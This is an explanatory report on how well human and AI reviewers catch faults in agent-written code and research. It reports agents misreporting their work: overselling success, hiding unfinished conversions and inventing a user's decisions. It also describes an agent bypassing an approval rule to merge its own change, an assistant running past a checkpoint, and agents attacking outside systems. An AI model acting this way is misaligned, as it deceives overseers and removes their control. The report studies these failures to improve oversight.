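A company can count the faults its reviewers catch, but not the ones they miss. If they caught 30 faults last month, there may have been 31 in total, or 300. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known number of faults and counting how many a reviewer finds.

### Planted faults

Few experiments have done this with people reviewing agents' work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls for controlled studies of how AI-written pull requests affect reviewers, including their fatigue, their automation bias and how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

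The closest results come from Oertel and colleagues' experiment, in which people missed a fifth of the faults planted in programs they had written with AI. Reviewers at work would probably miss more, because these participants knew there were faults to find and each program was short. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, most testers approved a dangerous command when they had not been warned.

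*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment much closer to AI research. Machine-learning researchers received an agent-written paper and its codebase and tried to identify the errors. They all got the same 36 planted errors, and some could also question an AI audit agent. The experiment tests whether the audit agent helps. It is less suited to measuring which errors people miss in ordinary work, because even the reviewers without the audit agent were looking for errors, whereas a supervisor usually expects the paper to be fine.

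Any detection rate also depends on which faults the experimenter plants. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows this with AI reviewers, using sets of five short Python functions with one bug in each. Claude found all the textbook mistakes every time, such as getting the leap-year rule wrong for century years. For bugs that could only be recognised with knowledge of the code's field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. One of these functions used the wrong method to estimate rates between known values. In all five runs of one test, the reviewer complained about a sorting assumption instead and declared the function correct.

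Five functions is a very small sample, and the percentages don't measure human performance. But human reviewers probably show a similar pattern, since the line that discarded the tutoring transcripts also looked like ordinary code.

Reviewers who know the code can catch a lot that automated tests miss. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers of real software projects to review AI-written pull requests that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. METR cautions that the models had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Maintainers may also reject a change because it is untidy, so a rejection doesn't always mean they found a fault. The result is still a good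 reason to keep people who know the code involved in review.

### Work that agents report as finished

Reviewers usually start with the agent's own account of what it did. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that these accounts can be misleading because agents oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished.

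In one case he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a codebase to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something, and to let the program be interrupted at various points. The agent wrote a sensible plan that included testing. It then wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no interruptions and did no testing. The existing tests passed because the code they checked hadn't changed.

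In its report, the agent described an "additive approach" that kept the old versions "for backward compatibility". The description was true and sounded like a careful engineering decision. A supervisor who read the report and saw the tests pass would have had no obvious reason to suspect that the program worked exactly as it had before. When Greenblatt asked how the new code worked, the agent still didn't mention what was missing. It admitted that it hadn't done the conversion only when he asked directly whether it had.

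He gives several other examples:

- An agent ran a script to set up some new computers and reported that the job was done, although the script had printed errors showing that it had failed.
- An agent built a set of questions that each took several steps to answer, but some of the questions included the result of an intermediate step. When he asked to see some of the data, it displayed a tidy sample and didn't mention the problem.
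- An agent merged several attempts at the same task and summarised the differences between them without clearly pointing out that one attempt had cheated. He wasted time tuning the result.

In the second and third cases, the agent identified the problem as soon as he asked about it. A supervisor can learn a lot from a quick, blunt question such as "did you complete the full instructions?" But she has to doubt the report enough to ask, and the accuracy of the answer depends on how well the agent understood what she wanted.

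Greenblatt doesn't think the agents were carrying out deliberate sabotage. He suspects that training rewarded them for looking successful on tasks that are hard to grade. He also can't always tell a misleading report from an honest mistake.

He acknowledges that his experience isn't typical. He gives agents very difficult tasks that are hard to check, and often leaves them running unattended for a long time. He expects much less of this behaviour when someone works closely with an agent on ordinary software. Most of his examples involve Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, and he thought it about 70% likely that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on tasks like his. He was less hopeful about work that even experts find hard to judge. AI developers are giving agents more of the long, loosely specified research tasks where he saw the most trouble, so his experience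 may be closer to theirs than to that of most software firms.

### How often agents overstate success

One researcher's examples can't show how common the problem is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the Docent team at the research organisation Transluce, tries to estimate this from 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some came from Transluce's own staff, and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of open-source developers' working sessions with agents.

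The team counted a session as "overselling" if the agent's messages alone would give a user too favourable a picture of the work, when the agent had the information to give an accurate one. For example, an agent might report that tests passed when it had never run them. An honest mistake about a confusing log could still count, but not as severe. Severe cases had to involve serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or flagrant behaviour, such as inventing a result.

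An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, labelled every session using a written rubric. The team refined the rubric over several rounds by spot-checking severe cases and comparing the judge's labels with human labels on a small set of sessions. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against each severe label and decided whether to keep it.

| Source of sessions | Sessions judged for overselling | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
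|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source developers | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce staff | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The judge marked each session at its worst moment, so a claim counted toward the 34.7% even if the agent corrected it three messages later or it concerned something minor. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a third of the work was faulty. In one borderline case, an agent listed a new link on a website under "Verified working" although it couldn't log in to see the page. The link was probably there, since the agent had written it into the code and the update had gone live, and the user could check by looking.

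It is unclear why the rate was six times as high among open-source developers. The two groups used different models for different tasks, and for the same reason the team warns against comparing models. More than three-quarters of the open-source sessions used Opus 4.6, so the figure mainly describes that model. The newer Opus 4.7 had a rate of 17.4%, which is encouraging, but its 46 sessions are too few to mean much.

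The severe rate is more useful to a supervisor. At 1.8%, someone who ran ten sessions a day would have a severe case about once every five or six days. She might notice some of them herself. In one session, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a project, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up the user's decisions, recorded them in a file for other agents to follow, and presented a summary. The user was baffled, since nobody had asked him anything, and he caught the fabrication because it concerned his own decisions. If the agent had made up sixteen measurements from a training run, he would have had no memory to check them against.

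This kind of count misses most omissions. The Docent team found that proving an agent had left something out required checking the whole session, so it chose not to measure some behaviours. The count would probably not have included the data-loading agent's failure to mention the discarded examples.

Some agents also bypassed the approval step itself. In one session, a project's rules required a person to approve each change before it merged. The agent removed that requirement, merged its own change and put the requirement back. The judge found some weakening of checks in 14.7% of the open-source sessions, with 1.9% severe, compared with 0.7% and none severe at Transluce. Almost half the severe cases came from a single user, possibly because his projects had unusually explicit review rules that an agent could break, so the rate for a typical user could be quite different.

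### Why a good report can carry little information

A supervisor learns something from a report of success only if faulty work is less likely than good work to produce one. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 changes are faulty, and the agent reports success on all 90 good ones. If it also reports success on one faulty change, 1 in 91 of its success reports is wrong, or about 1.1%. If it reports success on nine faulty changes, 9 in 99 are wrong, or about 9.1%, which is close to the 10% chance of a fault she would have assumed without reading any report. She learns almost nothing from the reports in the second case, though they read just like those in the first and probably reassure her just as much.

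She also uses the report to decide where to look. If the agent reports testing the interruptions, she will spend her time on something else. An overstated report therefore makes the fault it hides harder to find than if there were no report.

This fits with the earlier finding that only 1.7% of agents' pull-request descriptions badly contradicted the code. That analysis compared the agent's description of its changes with the actual changes. In Greenblatt's example, "I kept the old functions" describes the code accurately but gives the misleading impression that the agent finished the job. Someone can detect that only by comparing the code with the original request.

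Research results have a similar weakness. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by AI agents in a benchmark and found that unsupported numbers usually came from the agent's files but belonged to something other than what the paper described. For instance, a paper might say that a new method scored 71.4% when that score came from a different run. A supervisor who searches the logs for "71.4" will find it and may conclude that the claim is sound. An automated check that only looks for each number in the files accepts 87–95% of these misattributed numbers.

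To catch the error, she has to find out which run produced the number. *Beyond fabrication* tests a program that tries to do this automatically. People who checked 85 of the claims it certified agreed that 78 (92%) were traceable. But the program certified only about a quarter of the claims it examined, so somebody would still have to trace the rest by hand.

### A company where output doubled

If a lot of faulty work gets past approval, it ought to cause trouble later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of such trouble at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

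| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests that eventually merged | 91% | 85% |

Human review became less thorough, much as it did in the open-source projects described earlier. Reviewers each handled about twice as many pull requests, and they approved most of the extra ones without commenting.

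Yet reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it broke something, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. Developers wrote more reverts than before, but their total output grew faster. AI-written changes also didn't seem to need unusually many repairs. In the one or two weeks after such a change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature.

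This is the best evidence against the view that declining review must quickly lead to broken software. It covers one company over more than two years. No employee of the company is an author, and the company played no part in the analysis. Reviewers were also still paying attention. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge.

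### What a revert rate can detect

Before a fault can show up as a revert, somebody has to notice it, trace it to a particular change, and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. If *f* is the share of changes that are faulty, *n* is the chance that somebody notices the fault and traces it, and *u* is the chance that they then undo the change, the share of changes that people revert is

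*f* × *n* × *u*.

Suppose 4% of changes are faulty, and people notice and trace half of the faults and revert half of those. The revert rate is then 1% of all changes. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% but people notice and trace only a quarter of the faults, the revert rate is still 1%. So a flat revert rate may mean that quality has held up, or that quality and people's ability to notice faults have both fallen.

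The second explanation is unlikely for faults that crash something. This company sells software that other businesses use to support their own customers, and those businesses will complain whether or not an engineer has read the code. A flat revert rate is therefore fairly good evidence that the company didn't merge many changes that visibly broke its product, but poor evidence about a change like the new data loader, which crashes nothing and has no customers. Its *n* is close to zero, so a team could merge dozens of such changes without any reverts.

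Growth in output can also make the revert rate look lower than it is. Suppose people always revert 2% of changes two months after merging them, and output grows by 10% a month. If the team merged 1,000 changes two months ago, it merges 1,210 this month and reverts 20 of the old ones. Those 20 are about 1.7% of this month's total, although the changes are no better than before.

How long a study keeps counting repairs matters too. A fault with a 5% chance of being found in any given week has only about a 10% chance of being found within two weeks, and about an even chance of still being there after three months. He et al. consider their result on follow-up fixes only suggestive, partly because they couldn't see which files each fix had changed.

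One of their figures could be a sign of lower quality. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have used the time AI saved to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been repairing faults in the new code, and the data don't show which. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out problems their measures miss, such as incidents and code that is harder to maintain. They also consider this company an unusually favourable case because it had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new repositories, where AI helped most.

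### Surveys of production failures

Surveys by companies that sell software tools report worse results. According to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*, a New Relic survey found that a large majority of organisations had suffered at least one production failure linked to AI code in the previous six months. Respondents rated AI code highly at review, but the survey attributed nearly twice as many critical production problems to it as to peer-reviewed code written by people.

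The first result means very little. If only one AI-written change in a thousand causes a failure, a company that ships 2,000 of them in six months has an 86% chance of at least one failure. The chance would be the same if people had written the changes with the same failure rate. The second result would matter more if it held up, but the article doesn't explain how anyone decided which problems came from AI code, or how many organisations took part. New Relic sells software for monitoring running systems, so it benefits from the idea that review can't catch these faults. The survey does offer a plausible explanation for how faults get through. It suggests that AI code passes review easily because it is usually tidy and consistent, and that its weaknesses appear only under real use.

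### How long it takes to notice

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 give some idea of how long a company can take to discover what its own agents have done. Neither involved a supervisor approving a faulty change, so they are not evidence about the quality of review.

On 11–13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report of August 2026 and coverage in Fortune. In a separate investigation published in August, METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. At ten seconds each, one person would need about 194 hours to look through them.

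The other incident reportedly took much longer to discover. The agents accessed an Australian Medicare portal on 18 June, and OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later.

Two cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and both are known only because someone eventually discovered them. They also affected outside organisations that had their own reasons to look for intruders. A faulty data loader harms nobody outside the team, so no outsider would look for it.

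## Can AI reviewers make up for missing human context?

An AI reviewer can read every change, including the ones nobody has time to open. It can also check things a supervisor would be unlikely to check. In the data-loading example, it could list the sizes of all 1,400 training files in a few seconds and find that 400 are too small to fill a batch. How much this helps depends on how the team uses the reviewer.

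| Use | What it adds | What the supervisor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews in place of a person | Covers every change, quickly and cheaply | That it catches the faults that matter |
| Points a person to likely faults | Gives her particular lines to check | That nothing is wrong in the places it didn't mention |
| Summarises or explains the work | Supplies background she lacks | That the account is accurate and leaves out nothing important |

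### Bugs that people had already missed

Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website, and found that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached production. The company's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so each one the reviewer would have caught is a gain over what people had managed alone.

The figure doesn't give the reviewer's overall detection rate, however. Suppose engineers catch 240 of 300 bugs, and the AI reviewer catches 20 of the 60 they miss. It scores "a third" on Anthropic's test, regardless of how many of the other 240 it would have caught. Its overall detection rate would be 83% if it would have caught 230 of them, but only 13% if it would have caught 20.

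The test also doesn't measure false alarms. A reviewer that wrongly flags 5% of 10,000 sound changes produces 500 warnings to sort through, and engineers will probably stop reading the warnings if they find that most are wrong. The sample contains only bugs that caused an incident, so it excludes bugs that spoil an experiment without anyone noticing.

### How much do AI reviewers catch?

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built a benchmark that includes 1,000 real bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged. The other half got through and were fixed later. The researchers gave AI agents the original changes without telling them there was a bug, and counted the bug as found if it appeared among an agent's top five comments.

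The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those that people had missed, for about $3 and ten minutes per review. It averaged 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier. But the agent wrote about six comments per review, and the benchmark doesn't measure how many of the comments that didn't match a known bug were right.

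AI reviewers looked less reliable in a test that included correct changes as well as faulty ones. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the project's usual tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels classed 55 as wrong. At its default effort setting, Opus 5.5 accepted 26 of the 55 wrong changes (47%) and rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones. At a higher effort setting, it still accepted 25 of the wrong changes. The two smaller models did worse.

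About 167 of 1,000 such changes would be wrong, at the rate Shen and colleagues give for Django changes that pass the usual tests. A reviewer with Opus's error rates would accept about 79 of the wrong changes and 786 of the correct ones. The share of wrong changes among those accepted would fall from 16.7% to about 9%, which is a useful reduction but not enough to justify an end to checking.

Some of the acceptances may have been right, because the stricter tests may have checked for things the requests didn't require. An AI model that compared each test with the original request judged this possible in 32 of the 55 cases. On the other hand, two of the three researchers work at a company whose product uses this kind of AI review, so they had little reason to make it look bad.

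### Context that nobody wrote down

Yang and colleagues also tested agents on 800 changes to a large company's private code, where performance dropped by up to 25.5%. In the open-source projects, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 22.8% in the company's code. Finding the rest required knowing the project, reading other files, or running tests. The smaller share of visible bugs in the company's code explained about a fifth of the drop. Some of the remainder may come from gaps in the models' training data, which didn't cover some specialist knowledge.

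A supervisor who lacks context therefore can't assume that an AI reviewer has it. The reviewer may also believe what the author wrote. Yang and colleagues found cases where agents trusted misleading change descriptions or code comments. A report like the one in Greenblatt's example, which made an unfinished conversion sound like a careful design decision, could mislead an AI reviewer as easily as a person.

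*The Specification as Quality Gate* includes a small experiment on this problem. Four AI reviewers, two of them based on Anthropic models, examined five functions that each broke a rule from a specialised field. One function swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes and piston aircraft 30. Gemini caught the mistake in all five runs. Claude missed it every time and stated that the swapped values were the official rule. Another function broke a rule about which medical codes can serve as a patient's main diagnosis, and none of the four reviewers ever caught it.

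These rules were published, so a model could in principle have learned them in training, but it could not have learned why an engineer added a two-second pause to her team's nightly test. An AI reviewer could use that reason if somebody recorded it. In an early run of a related experiment, comments in the code accidentally stated the rules, and the reviewer could simply compare the code with them. An AI reviewer can thus make up for written context that the supervisor has never read, and can probably search for it more thoroughly than she would, but it has no access to what her colleagues know and haven't written down.

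### Shared mistakes

A team might hope that a person and an AI reviewer will cover for each other. If each misses 20% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same faults, both miss 20%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In between, when each misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *φ*, the share that both miss is

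*m*² + *φm*(1 − *m*).

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured correlations between reviewers' errors on safety-related questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. The correlation was 0.41 between people's errors and a model's, and 0.60 between the errors of two models from different companies. If each reviewer missed 20% of faults, a person and a model would both miss 10.6% of them, and two models would both miss 13.6%. The correlations might be different for code, but they suggest that adding a person to an AI reviewer would catch more faults than adding a second, equally accurate AI.

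Yang and colleagues' results show a similar overlap. The researchers built the benchmark so that people had caught half of the bugs. The best agent missed about 20% of the bugs that people had caught and 36% of those that people had missed. People and the agent together would have caught 82.1% of all the bugs, compared with about 86% if their misses had been unrelated. The two groups of bugs may have differed in other ways, but it makes sense that bugs that are hard for people to see are often hard for agents too.

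Running the same reviewer again seems to add very little. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of Opus's reviews, it gave the same verdict every time. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an AI auditor examined each of 24 medical prediction models three times. Each model had a planted flaw, and the auditor found 23 of the flaws in all three runs and missed the other in all three. A conventional script found all 24, but its designers had built it to look for such flaws, which almost guaranteed that result. If a team knows exactly which fault it is worried about, a simple script may be a better second check than another model.

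An AI reviewer may be more likely to share the writer's errors when the two models are similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models as judges of other models' answers and found that a judge marked a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer itself. Some judges also substantially overrated models from their own provider. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models that behaved more like themselves, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy.

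Newer and stronger judges have not removed the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge built for grading, and found that both made many of the same errors, even when the researchers used more expensive language models. Some of these may not have been errors, because the human graders who supplied the correct answers disagreed with each other and followed unwritten conventions. None of these three studies tested code review, where an AI reviewer can run the code instead of relying on its first impression.

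Anthropic describes the bugs in its finding about past incidents as mistakes that its engineers had missed in code they wrote. Claude now writes most of the company's code, so the automated reviewer mainly checks the work of a similar model. If Claude tends to overlook the kinds of mistake it makes, the reviewer would catch fewer than a third of the bugs that now get past people. The published figure doesn't separate code written by people from code written by Claude, so it can't be used to check this.

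### People working with an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer can give a human reviewer a list of likely faults instead of replacing her. In 2024 OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of AI-generated code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

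Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review small programs containing planted faults. Some reviews started from scratch and others from a list of GPT-4 comments, which on average covered 42% of the faults. The typical developer reported half of the faults with or without the list. Developers who had the list kept most of its comments but found hardly any of the planted faults it missed, apparently because they concentrated on the lines it mentioned. They did report more minor problems than developers working without it.

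GPT-4 is out of date, and a current model would probably supply a better list of faults. Tufano and colleagues anticipated this by giving some developers a list of every planted fault and telling them that an AI had written it. Those developers usually reported all of the faults, but they didn't save any time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

Reviewers may feel obliged to check whatever the AI adds. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at a company in late 2024, in which reviews took longer when reviewers could see AI-written fixes alongside the code. Engineers said they felt they had to vet the fixes before approving anything. The delay disappeared when the company showed the fixes to the code's author and hid them from reviewers by default.

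AI reviewers also comment on a narrower range of things than human reviewers do. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that more than 95% of AI reviewers' comments were about defects or improvements to the code, while human reviewers also asked questions to understand the change and shared knowledge with colleagues. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI's code suggestions and 56.5% of those from people. They may have passed over some correct AI suggestions because a machine is easier to ignore than a colleague. But a team that leaves review to AI could lose one of the main ways its members learn the context they need.

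### When help makes people worse

AI help can make people less likely to correct the AI. Shi and colleagues collected judgements from 416 people, some working alone and others with AI help, and compared majority answers from groups of three. One kind of help showed three possible answers in random order, each with a short argument. It hardly changed overall accuracy (62.5% without help, 61.7% with it), but on questions the model got wrong when working alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A second kind of help, which used another model and divided each question into smaller parts, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but had nearly the same effect on the questions its model got wrong.

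Out of 1,000 questions, the first model alone would get about 347 wrong. People working alone would answer about 127 of those 347 correctly, while people with help would answer only about 71 correctly. The help made up for this loss by improving people's answers to questions the model already got right, which is of little use to a supervisor whose job is to catch the model's mistakes.

The participants were online workers, not engineers, and Shi and colleagues didn't design the comparison to prove that the help caused the difference. Current models also still do fairly badly on the tasks used. An engineer working on her own code might resist wrong suggestions more often, though the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment also followed the AI's lead.

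Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, got better results by changing what people saw. An AI fact-checker working alone correctly judged the accuracy of 87.7% of 1,918 AI-written sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. When people judged only the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident and the AI judged the rest, the combined accuracy rose to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when those people could also see the search results and quotations that the AI had found.

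When the AI also showed its verdict and its confidence, people relied on it too much. As people got better at the task, seeing the evidence stopped helping them, and the versions that steered them towards an answer made them less accurate. A team that tests an AI assistant in its first week may therefore misjudge its value.

This also suggests that explanations will help a supervisor most when they give specific facts she can check. She can check "These 400 files contain fewer than 64 examples each, and this line discards them" in a minute and ask a colleague about it, whereas "The new loader batches the data correctly" only gives her a verdict to accept. Even with a specific explanation, she still has to trust that it includes the facts that matter. An AI that treats discarding leftovers as routine may explain the whole change accurately without mentioning the discarded files.

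Even a specific finding from an AI reviewer can be hard to confirm. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One scientist was impressed that the AI had found a problem in the raw code, which a human reviewer wouldn't have opened, and noted that if the AI was right, the paper's core data were wrong. Another thought an AI reviewer was probably right that a check was missing, but hadn't read all the code and so couldn't rule out that the authors had done it elsewhere. In two cases, the scientist used Claude Code, another AI tool, to check whether an AI's finding was valid.

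### Should AI review replace human review?

People who want AI to take over review can point to how little of the work people now read. In the earlier example, where output rose eightfold, the team could read only 10% of its changes. If its reviewers catch 80% of the faults in what they read, they catch 8% of all the faults. An AI reviewer that reads everything and catches only a third of the faults would find about four times as many. With that much output, most changes will get an AI review or none, which is roughly what the OpenAI researcher roon meant by having no real choice.

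Yang and colleagues discuss applying the idea to the whole development process in a "lights-off" software factory, where AI both writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision. Bodkin and colleagues quote Cherny's list of steps, which ends with hundreds or thousands of agents running, most of them started by Claude, while people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". AI reviewers are improving quickly, so arguments against this approach based on today's miss rates may not hold for long.

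Bodkin and colleagues take the opposite view, writing that approving AI-written work without comprehension "is meaningless" and that researchers who don't know what the AI produced are less likely to notice when it has cheated or misunderstood the task. A flaw that reaches a trained model may never be found, and fixing it can be expensive because the company has to train the model again. *The Specification as Quality Gate* objects that AI review is circular if nobody has stated what the code is for, since the reviewer can only check the code against itself. It recommends that people first write requirements that a computer can test, and use AI review only for the questions of structure and design that such tests can't answer.

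*The Final Bottleneck*, an essay by a developer, supports part of each side. It argues that if machines write the code, machines should review it too, so that whatever reaches a person has already passed the toughest check available. But a machine can't be held responsible for the result, so people still need to understand it. The developer worries that people will end up approving a large batch of finished work each morning without reading it. One alternative is to accept less work. The maintainers of Pi, an open-source project, automatically close pull requests from anyone they don't already trust. An AI company could similarly limit how much its agents submit, although it would lose some of the speed it wanted from them.

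"Meaningless" is too strong if approval is meant to keep faults out. An engineer has good reason to merge a change that a well-tested check has passed, even if she never reads the code. Bodkin and colleagues have a stronger case if approval is meant to show that a person exercised informed control, because an AI reviewer's verdict doesn't give the engineer the understanding that such control requires.

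An AI reviewer used only to keep faults out still has to be reliable on the kind of work it checks. The evidence so far comes mostly from ordinary software bugs, and much less is known about faults that leave a program running but change what an experiment measures. Chan and colleagues propose "oversight red-teaming", in which a company directs an AI to subvert the research process, for example by sabotaging experiments, to test whether its oversight systems detect it. A company could test for honest mistakes in the same way, by planting some in its own research code along with correct changes to measure false alarms. It would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the reviewer's model, because Yang and colleagues found that some newer models missed bugs that their predecessors had caught.

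## Which tools and working practices help supervisors?

An AI reviewer takes over some of the supervisor's reading, while other proposals try to help her do her own part better. Mitchell and colleagues list many of these, from questions that make her think before she approves something to limits on how long she may work without a break. Their position paper draws on older research and includes no experiment. They recommend using several measures together, which makes sense because supervisors miss faults for different reasons. A supervisor may have lost track of the agents, lack the background to judge their work, or have more to review than she can read.

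### Displays that help people keep track

Showing more of the agents' work to a supervisor who has lost track can easily overload her. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a system of five agents that had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a supervisor would need half an hour to read them all to check the names of two cities.

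Summaries of the log seem to work better, though the tests have been small. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a study in which 12 people looked for agents' errors using three kinds of summary. They found the most errors with a "specification" summary, which they also preferred to a flowchart and a version with citations. In a final study, another 12 people found errors faster with a new interface, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. But *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports that the new interface increased their confidence more than their accuracy. That could be a problem, because a supervisor who feels more certain may stop looking sooner.

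Passi and Singh recommend showing supervisors only what they need to notice a failure while they can still act on it. They observed a biology laboratory testing agents on fruit fly data, where one task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher checked a simple plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, he can tell, without reading any code, that something has gone wrong.

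The same researcher described a fault that such a plot may not reveal. Python counts from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language, counts from one. If an agent moves data between them without allowing for this, every label shifts by one video frame and the plot still looks fine. A good display makes some faults obvious, but someone has to anticipate them first.

Other displays show how an agent has changed the structure of a codebase. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) presents one to help developers evaluate an agent's work or redirect the agent. This could help a supervisor returning to an agent after half an hour. It would be less useful for the data loader, where the structure of the code was fine.

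### Pauses that agents can't skip

Most of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026) didn't want constant interruptions from agents. Eleven preferred to check in at key milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. These preferences may differ from what would help them catch faults. More than half also worried about subtle bugs getting through review.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what an agent may do alone, and letting it finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review. The agent would have to stop before a consequential step, and might offer several options instead of asking for a yes or no. A supervisor might then see one prompt about deleting a dataset instead of 40 about harmless commands. She has more reason to read a rare prompt, but could still learn to click through it if the answer was always yes.

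Pauses for human review also have to be compulsory. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) describes a team that used an AI assistant to build a grading system. The finished system requires a person to accept or override every grade the AI proposes. But while building it, the team had stated its own checkpoint for the assistant only as a preference, and the assistant continued past it. No single step looked like a violation. The team has since turned its checkpoints into hard stops.

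This is one team's experience, but it fits the earlier case of an agent that switched off a project's approval requirement to merge its own change. A company should therefore enforce a pause through permissions that the agent can't change.

Even a compulsory pause gives the supervisor only a chance to notice a problem. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a comparison of oversight methods for computer-use agents. The choice of method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected users' ability to correct those actions.

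### Fewer agents and fresher reviewers

In the earlier example of a supervisor who spent five minutes with each agent in turn, going from eight agents to four cut the time each agent went unobserved from 35 minutes to 15. A company could limit the number of agents per supervisor, but a fixed number would be crude, because four agents fixing typos need less attention than one changing the training data, and an agent may start sub-agents that the limit doesn't count. Limiting the amount of unreviewed work each supervisor has might work better.

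Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforcing breaks, rotating people between tasks, and dividing long or high-stakes oversight into shifts. They point out that these measures work even after a supervisor's judgement has deteriorated, because they don't depend on her noticing that she is tired. A company could also look for signs of fatigue, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance. An employer could use the data to judge performance, and reviewers who knew about the monitoring could leave each change open for longer without reading it.

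Rotation can also make the lack of context worse. A reviewer who has just arrived is alert, but she is less likely to know that 400 of the training files are unusually small. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a form of rotation in which people alternate between doing the same task with AI and without it. They would stay with a system they know and keep practising the work, but the team would lose some of the speed it gained from agents.

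### Writing down the context

When agents and reviewers lack context because nobody recorded it, the simplest remedy is to write more of it down. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026), five software practitioners described how their teams supervise AI-assisted work. One estimated that two-thirds of the time now goes into refining the specification, which states what the software should do. He said a weak specification leads directly to weak code, because a language model doesn't object to it as an experienced engineer would.

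The biologists in Passi and Singh's study disagreed about how much detail to put in a prompt. A short prompt leaves methodological decisions to the agent, but to write a very detailed one, the scientist must do much of the thinking she wanted to delegate. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the detailed prompt cost more to run.

A specification also includes only what its writer thinks of. If the supervisor had known to write "keep the leftover examples", she would probably have noticed the line that discarded them. But other people can add to the specification. The colleague who collected the tutoring transcripts could add a rule that every training example must reach the model, and the rule would apply even to changes by people who had never heard of the transcripts.

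Decision records do the same for choices people made in the past. One of Stolze and Strässle's interviewees couldn't change parts of a system because he could no longer trace why they were there. A two-line comment beside the pause in the nightly test, explaining that the server had crashed without it, would have reached both the agent and the reviewer. But such records need upkeep. One interviewee noted that documents and code could contradict each other, leaving it unclear which an agent should follow.

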